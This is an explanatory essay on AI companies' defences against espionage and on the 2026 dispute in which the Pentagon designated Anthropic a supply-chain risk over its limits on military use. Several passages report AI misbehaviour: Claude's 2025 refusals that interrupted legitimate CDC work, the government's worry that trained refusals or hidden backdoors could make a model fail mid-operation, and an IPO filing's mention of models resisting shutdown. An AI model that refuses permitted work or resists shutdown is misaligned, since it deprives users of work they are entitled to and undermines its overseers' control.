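The idea that companies are responding to a threat fits these measures better than it fits their military contracts, because turnstiles bring in no revenue and separating teams slows down their work. The threat that prompted the measures is harder to identify. OpenAI hired its security chief more than a year before it found the recorder, and the Financial Times account doesn't date most of the other changes. The companies may also want to stop leaks to competitors and journalists, which would require many of the same measures.

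OpenAI's handling of the recorder shows a change in its behaviour. In 2023 it did not report the forum breach to the FBI because it believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign state. In 2026 it referred the recorder to the bureau, which made an arrest nine days after the discovery. The 2026 case was easier because there was a named suspect who was still coming to work. But the company now also describes protecting its technology as "a matter of national importance", language that would have been out of place in its explanation of the 2023 breach.

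Software that flags employees who open unusual files or copy internal messages can catch a spy, but unlike a turnstile, it can also expose someone collecting evidence of a safety problem. The National noted that OpenAI has faced many complaints from its own employees about its approach to regulation. If the team that looks for spies reports to the executives a whistleblower is criticising, staff may reasonably keep their concerns to themselves. A company could reduce this risk by letting an independent person decide when investigators may read an employee's messages.

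### What vetting can catch

Vetting before hiring works best against lies about the past. An employer can discover that an applicant's degree is false, that a reference is a friend or that the person in the video interview doesn't match the passport photograph. It can also defeat much of the North Korean scheme by handing new employees their laptops in person.

A records check alone is weaker. In July 2024 the security training firm KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a North Korean after four video interviews and a background check, which the applicant passed by using a real American's identity. The company noticed only when the new employee's laptop began loading malicious software.

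Vetting is less useful against someone with a genuine history. Alfozan had a degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a master's from Berkeley, and had interned at Meta and Microsoft. He had been a lawful permanent resident since 2020, according to Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*. An ordinary background check would probably have found nothing alarming, and no check can detect a plan the applicant has not yet made. Prosecutors date Alfozan's questions about meeting rooms to August and September 2026, more than a year after he joined.

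A routine search of the room exposed the recorder. OpenAI might have been warned earlier if it had monitored its internal tool for employees asking about meetings they had no reason to attend. Ding's case also supports monitoring, since Google already had the logs that showed his uploads. For employees with a clean record, limiting their access and monitoring how they use it protects a company more than a longer application form does.

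A government security clearance would also let investigators search intelligence files and interview people who know the applicant. The applicant would have to disclose foreign relatives, contacts and money, and lying on the form is a crime. Clearance holders must report certain foreign contacts and travel, so an employee who exchanged messages with a foreign royal about a new job would have had to report them or break the rules.

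But a government body has to sponsor each security clearance, normally because the person will work with classified information, and most research at AI companies is not classified. A cleared employee can still betray an employer, as the NSA learned from Edward Snowden. Clearances are also generally open only to American citizens. That rule would have excluded Alfozan, but not Abouammo, an American citizen and Twitter manager whom a jury did convict of working for Saudi Arabia.

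### The cost to foreign-born researchers

A citizenship rule would also exclude many of the people who build frontier models. Harris and Harris reported an estimate that most research staff at the leading American companies come from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo counted a broader group, researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those working at American institutions, 38 per cent had earned their first degree in China and 37 per cent in the United States.

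MacroPolo's figures include university researchers, and the country of a first degree is only a rough guide to nationality. Some of the researchers have since become American citizens. Even so, a company that hired only people with purely American backgrounds could not hire most of this group.

Less drastic rules also have drawbacks. A researcher who waits six months for approval to join a project may take a job elsewhere, and one whose colleagues stop sharing results with her will get less done. The China Initiative showed how suspicion of a whole group can discourage scientists who have done nothing wrong. After Alfozan's arrest, employers may ask other Saudi engineers questions they do not ask anyone else.

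Suspicion can also make a company less secure. Anthropic warned that states may put pressure on its employees, and people with relatives in an authoritarian country are especially vulnerable. An employee whose parents get a visit from the security services has a strong reason to say nothing if reporting it would probably mean losing the job or access to the project. A company would be more likely to hear about the threat in time if it promised to keep such employees in work, moved them temporarily to less sensitive projects and helped them contact the FBI.

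## 2026: When national security powers are used against a company

An AI company that reports a spy to the FBI is asking for help from a government that also buys its products, controls its exports and can exclude it from defence work. In 2026 the US government used those powers against Anthropic, which had been asking it for protection since March 2025. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security and whose products the government may restrict. The dispute was over whether a supplier may limit how the armed forces use an AI model, and did not involve theft.

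### What each side wanted

The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

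In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that the lawmakers who wrote surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

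The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The Pentagon objected to a contractor adding its own limits to those in the law. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated with Amodei. He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. Although a commander could hardly wait for that call in the middle of an operation, the proposal would have relaxed the two bans, and it did not affect the many uses Anthropic already allowed.

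Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Media reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the questions made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before it acted against the company that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

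### The February orders

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

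The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told every company that did business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and others stopped using Claude within days, and the agency that looks after America's nuclear weapons paused work that relied on it.

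Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and the Pentagon told its staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days. Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo, where he wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law and again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close" to a deal.

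### The government's case

The Pentagon's argument is based on how a model acquires its limits. A company trains a model to refuse certain tasks, but nobody can find all the refusals by reading the weights, and each new version could add more. If Anthropic disapproved of a lawful operation, the Pentagon might learn this only when Claude failed to do its job. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told an appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

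One incident partly supports this worry. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. The refusals interrupted legitimate government work, though nobody has shown that they were malicious. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute. He argued that Lin had underestimated the uncertainty the military faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

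Anthropic answered that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. An installed model does not change, and the department and its cloud providers test each replacement before using it. Michael had told the court on March 17 that Anthropic might well shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he filed a second statement that dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. The government also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other companies' models.

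The Pentagon has good reason to care about a supplier's intentions, because tests can miss a well-hidden backdoor. But it produced no evidence that Anthropic had ever planned to tamper with a model. A company planning secret sabotage would also be unlikely to announce in advance which uses it opposed.

Distrust is a good enough reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and Lin noted that nobody disputed its right to do so. Distrust can also justify keeping Claude out of the systems that contractors build for the armed forces, but it does not justify making an aircraft manufacturer stop using Claude in its accounts department.

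### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
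| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Decision | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in late November | Set aside | In force; Anthropic had asked for a rehearing |

In March, Lin blocked the February orders and the first designation, and in August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that Hegseth had no authority to make other companies boycott Anthropic, and that the government had punished the company for criticising it. In April, the judges in Washington refused to suspend the second designation while they considered it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing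 military technology during a war, which the United States was then fighting with Iran.

In the September ruling, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the 2018 law did not require a bad motive. He found it sufficient that Anthropic shapes what Claude will do. He accepted that a model does not change once installed, but said the Pentagon could not rely on systems "trapped in amber". He also agreed that Hegseth could break with Anthropic completely instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

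The laws' different wording explains much of the judges' disagreement, and Katsas had "no quarrel" with how Lin read the older law. But they did disagree about free speech. Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, whereas Lin thought it had wanted to make an example of a critic.

The order of events partly supports Katsas. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal, and tied it to the contract. But newspapers had been reporting the dispute for weeks by then, and the official memo included complaints about Anthropic's public statements. The Pentagon probably stopped buying Claude because of the refusal, but the language and breadth of the February orders are easier to explain as punishment.

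The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. Because the 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate and deceptive subversion, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between giving in and being treated as a national security threat. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said the ruling created uncertainty for contractors.

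On October 13 Anthropic asked the appeals court for a rehearing, including one by the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that covers "every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on November 18, saying the case raised no question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

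Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those reversals show that the court is willing to overturn such rulings, but not how often it declines to review them.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

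Michael repeated on CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic was "definitely" a risk. He said its terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those categories are much broader than the two limits in the court record. He may have been describing terms that Anthropic had offered to drop.

### The June export restrictions

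In June 2026 the government restricted exports of two of Anthropic's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. All customers, including Americans, lost access to both models before the government lifted the restrictions.

The government had an interest in who could use Mythos because hackers could use it to find software flaws. Michael had told CNBC in May that the model was particularly good at finding and patching such flaws, and called it "a separate national security moment".

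The June shutdown was a broader loss of control for Anthropic than the supply-chain designation. The designation affects companies that work for the Pentagon, while the shutdown also reached businesses that had never dealt with the Pentagon. Anthropic had long argued for keeping advanced chips from China because of what a rival could do with powerful AI. The same argument can support restrictions on the models trained with those chips.

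### The view from allied countries

A hospital in Germany or a bank in Japan can lose access to an American model because of a decision in Washington that neither it nor its government had any part in. The June shutdown was brief, but it showed that customers in allied countries were not protected. A business can reduce the risk by using several suppliers or by running a downloadable model on its own computers, which no foreign government can switch off. Some of the most capable downloadable models are Chinese, so American restrictions meant to protect a lead over China could send allied customers to Chinese developers.

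The limits Anthropic defended also protect foreigners less than they protect Americans. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, but its terms permitted some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. OpenAI's published limit likewise covers "domestic" surveillance. A European who remembers the NSA tapping Google's cables might reasonably see the dispute as an argument about American rights.

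US allies benefit from AI companies' security work. In July, OpenAI listed cyber defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These partnerships can help allies find and fix flaws in their networks, but would not keep a model available if the US government restricted it.

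### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic filed the documents for its share sale while it was still fighting the Pentagon in court. Its 2025 Pentagon award was small compared with its other sales. The award was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most about $100 million a year. That is about 0.3 per cent of the $35 billion in revenue that the newsletter thezvi gives for the 12 months to September 2026.

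Anthropic could easily afford to lose the Pentagon as a direct customer. The greater danger was losing other businesses that might have to choose between Claude and defence work. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the February orders, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", though this was the company's own estimate and a large figure helped its case.

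In the filing, Anthropic warns that governments could harm its business. A serious AI accident at any company could bring "sweeping regulatory responses", and regulators could impose new charges on data centres, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic also says that it gets much of its revenue through a few customers and distributors, and names SpaceX and Microsoft among the customers. Losing one of those customers might cost it far more than losing its Pentagon contract.

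The same filing lists state-sponsored hackers among its risks, which take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Other risks include lawsuits, insurance and models that resist being shut down. The list is too long to show how Anthropic ranks these risks, but it doesn't suggest that the company organises its business around state-sponsored hacking.

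Anthropic's conduct in February is better evidence of its priorities. Two days before the company refused to give up its limits, Hegseth had told it that he would cut it off from the Pentagon's partners as well as the Pentagon. Anthropic therefore knowingly risked much more than one contract, which counts against the idea that it engages with national security mainly for revenue. But the company also markets itself to businesses as the safety-minded AI company, and giving up its limits under pressure could have damaged that reputation, so refusing may have served its commercial interests as well as its principles.

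Anthropic could still raise money after the designation. Eight weeks after the appeals court upheld it, the company raised $81.3 billion in the largest share sale on record, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The government had already cited the company's rising value as a sign that it was not being harmed. Lin replied that her March order had prevented much of the damage, so the share sale doesn't show what the original February orders would have done.

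### Companies that kept their defence work

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. According to the principles OpenAI published in July, its contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance, the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, or "high-stakes automated decisions". As written, these limits are at least as strict as the ones Anthropic wanted.

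The Pentagon may have accepted OpenAI's limits because they restate existing law or let the department interpret them. Amodei, who was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract, called the safety measures in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press later published. OpenAI also presented its role more modestly, writing that companies should "help inform" decisions about military AI and not make them alone. If the limits are as firm as OpenAI says, the government's objection to Anthropic was less about the restrictions than about who would make the final decisions.

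A year earlier, Google had dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, although many of its employees valued it. As a result, the company did not have to defend that promise against Hegseth's new contract rule.

Palantir, though not a frontier AI company, kept supplying Ukraine after the alleged Russian operation against its staff. A company that fully satisfies its own government may still have to pay for security guards because of threats from another state.

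### What a company gains and what it risks

Government help has been most useful where companies lack legal powers. The FBI could search Linwei Ding's home and arrest the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, and the NSA could endorse accusations against Chinese distillers. Companies that work with the agencies also gain political standing. Congress invited Anthropic to testify about Chinese hackers, and the White House adopted several measures the company had asked for.

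Some of the risks come from becoming a supplier. A ban on Claude in federal agencies hurts Anthropic only if the agencies and their contractors use it, and the more of them use it, the more business the government can threaten. Selling to armed forces can also make a company a target for their enemies, as the untested allegations in the Palantir case suggest.

A company faces other risks whether or not it sells to the government. Washington can restrict the export of its powerful models. Asking for protection may make these restrictions easier to justify, because a company that calls its models a national asset has accepted part of the argument for controlling them. Employees can be harmed too, since foreign citizens generally cannot get government clearances.

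A company can limit some of this risk by seeking government protection separately from selling to the government. It does not need a Pentagon contract to report a theft to the FBI or receive a warning about hackers. But some of the most secure chips and encryption devices are available only for government work.

### Cooperating on security while refusing some uses

For the first two years, the Pentagon worked with Anthropic under both of the company's limits. It cleared the company for classified work and bought its product, and the court record contains no security complaint from that period.

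Anthropic and the government also continued to cooperate after the break. The Pentagon used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks failed, according to the CNBC report that Freedom Bunker summarises. In April Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos and gave government partners access to it, and Amodei held talks at the White House. According to press reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the NSA had begun using the model. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was arguing in another court that month that Anthropic was too dangerous to have in its supply chain.

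In December, the Financial Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures triggered US encryption warning* (2026) reported that discoveries by the two companies had prompted a warning that AI would threaten encryption sooner than expected, so officials evidently still wanted information from Anthropic.

A company can therefore help with security and refuse some military uses as long as the government tolerates this, and the September ruling makes it easier for the government to stop doing so. All the leading companies train their models to refuse some requests, and under Katsas's reading of the 2018 law, an honest refusal can count as manipulation. OpenAI's limits could lead to the same designation if a future defence secretary disliked them. Unless the full court or Congress narrows the law, a supplier's best protection is to be hard to replace. Hegseth implied that Anthropic was replaceable when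 he told Amodei in February that he had plenty of other vendors.
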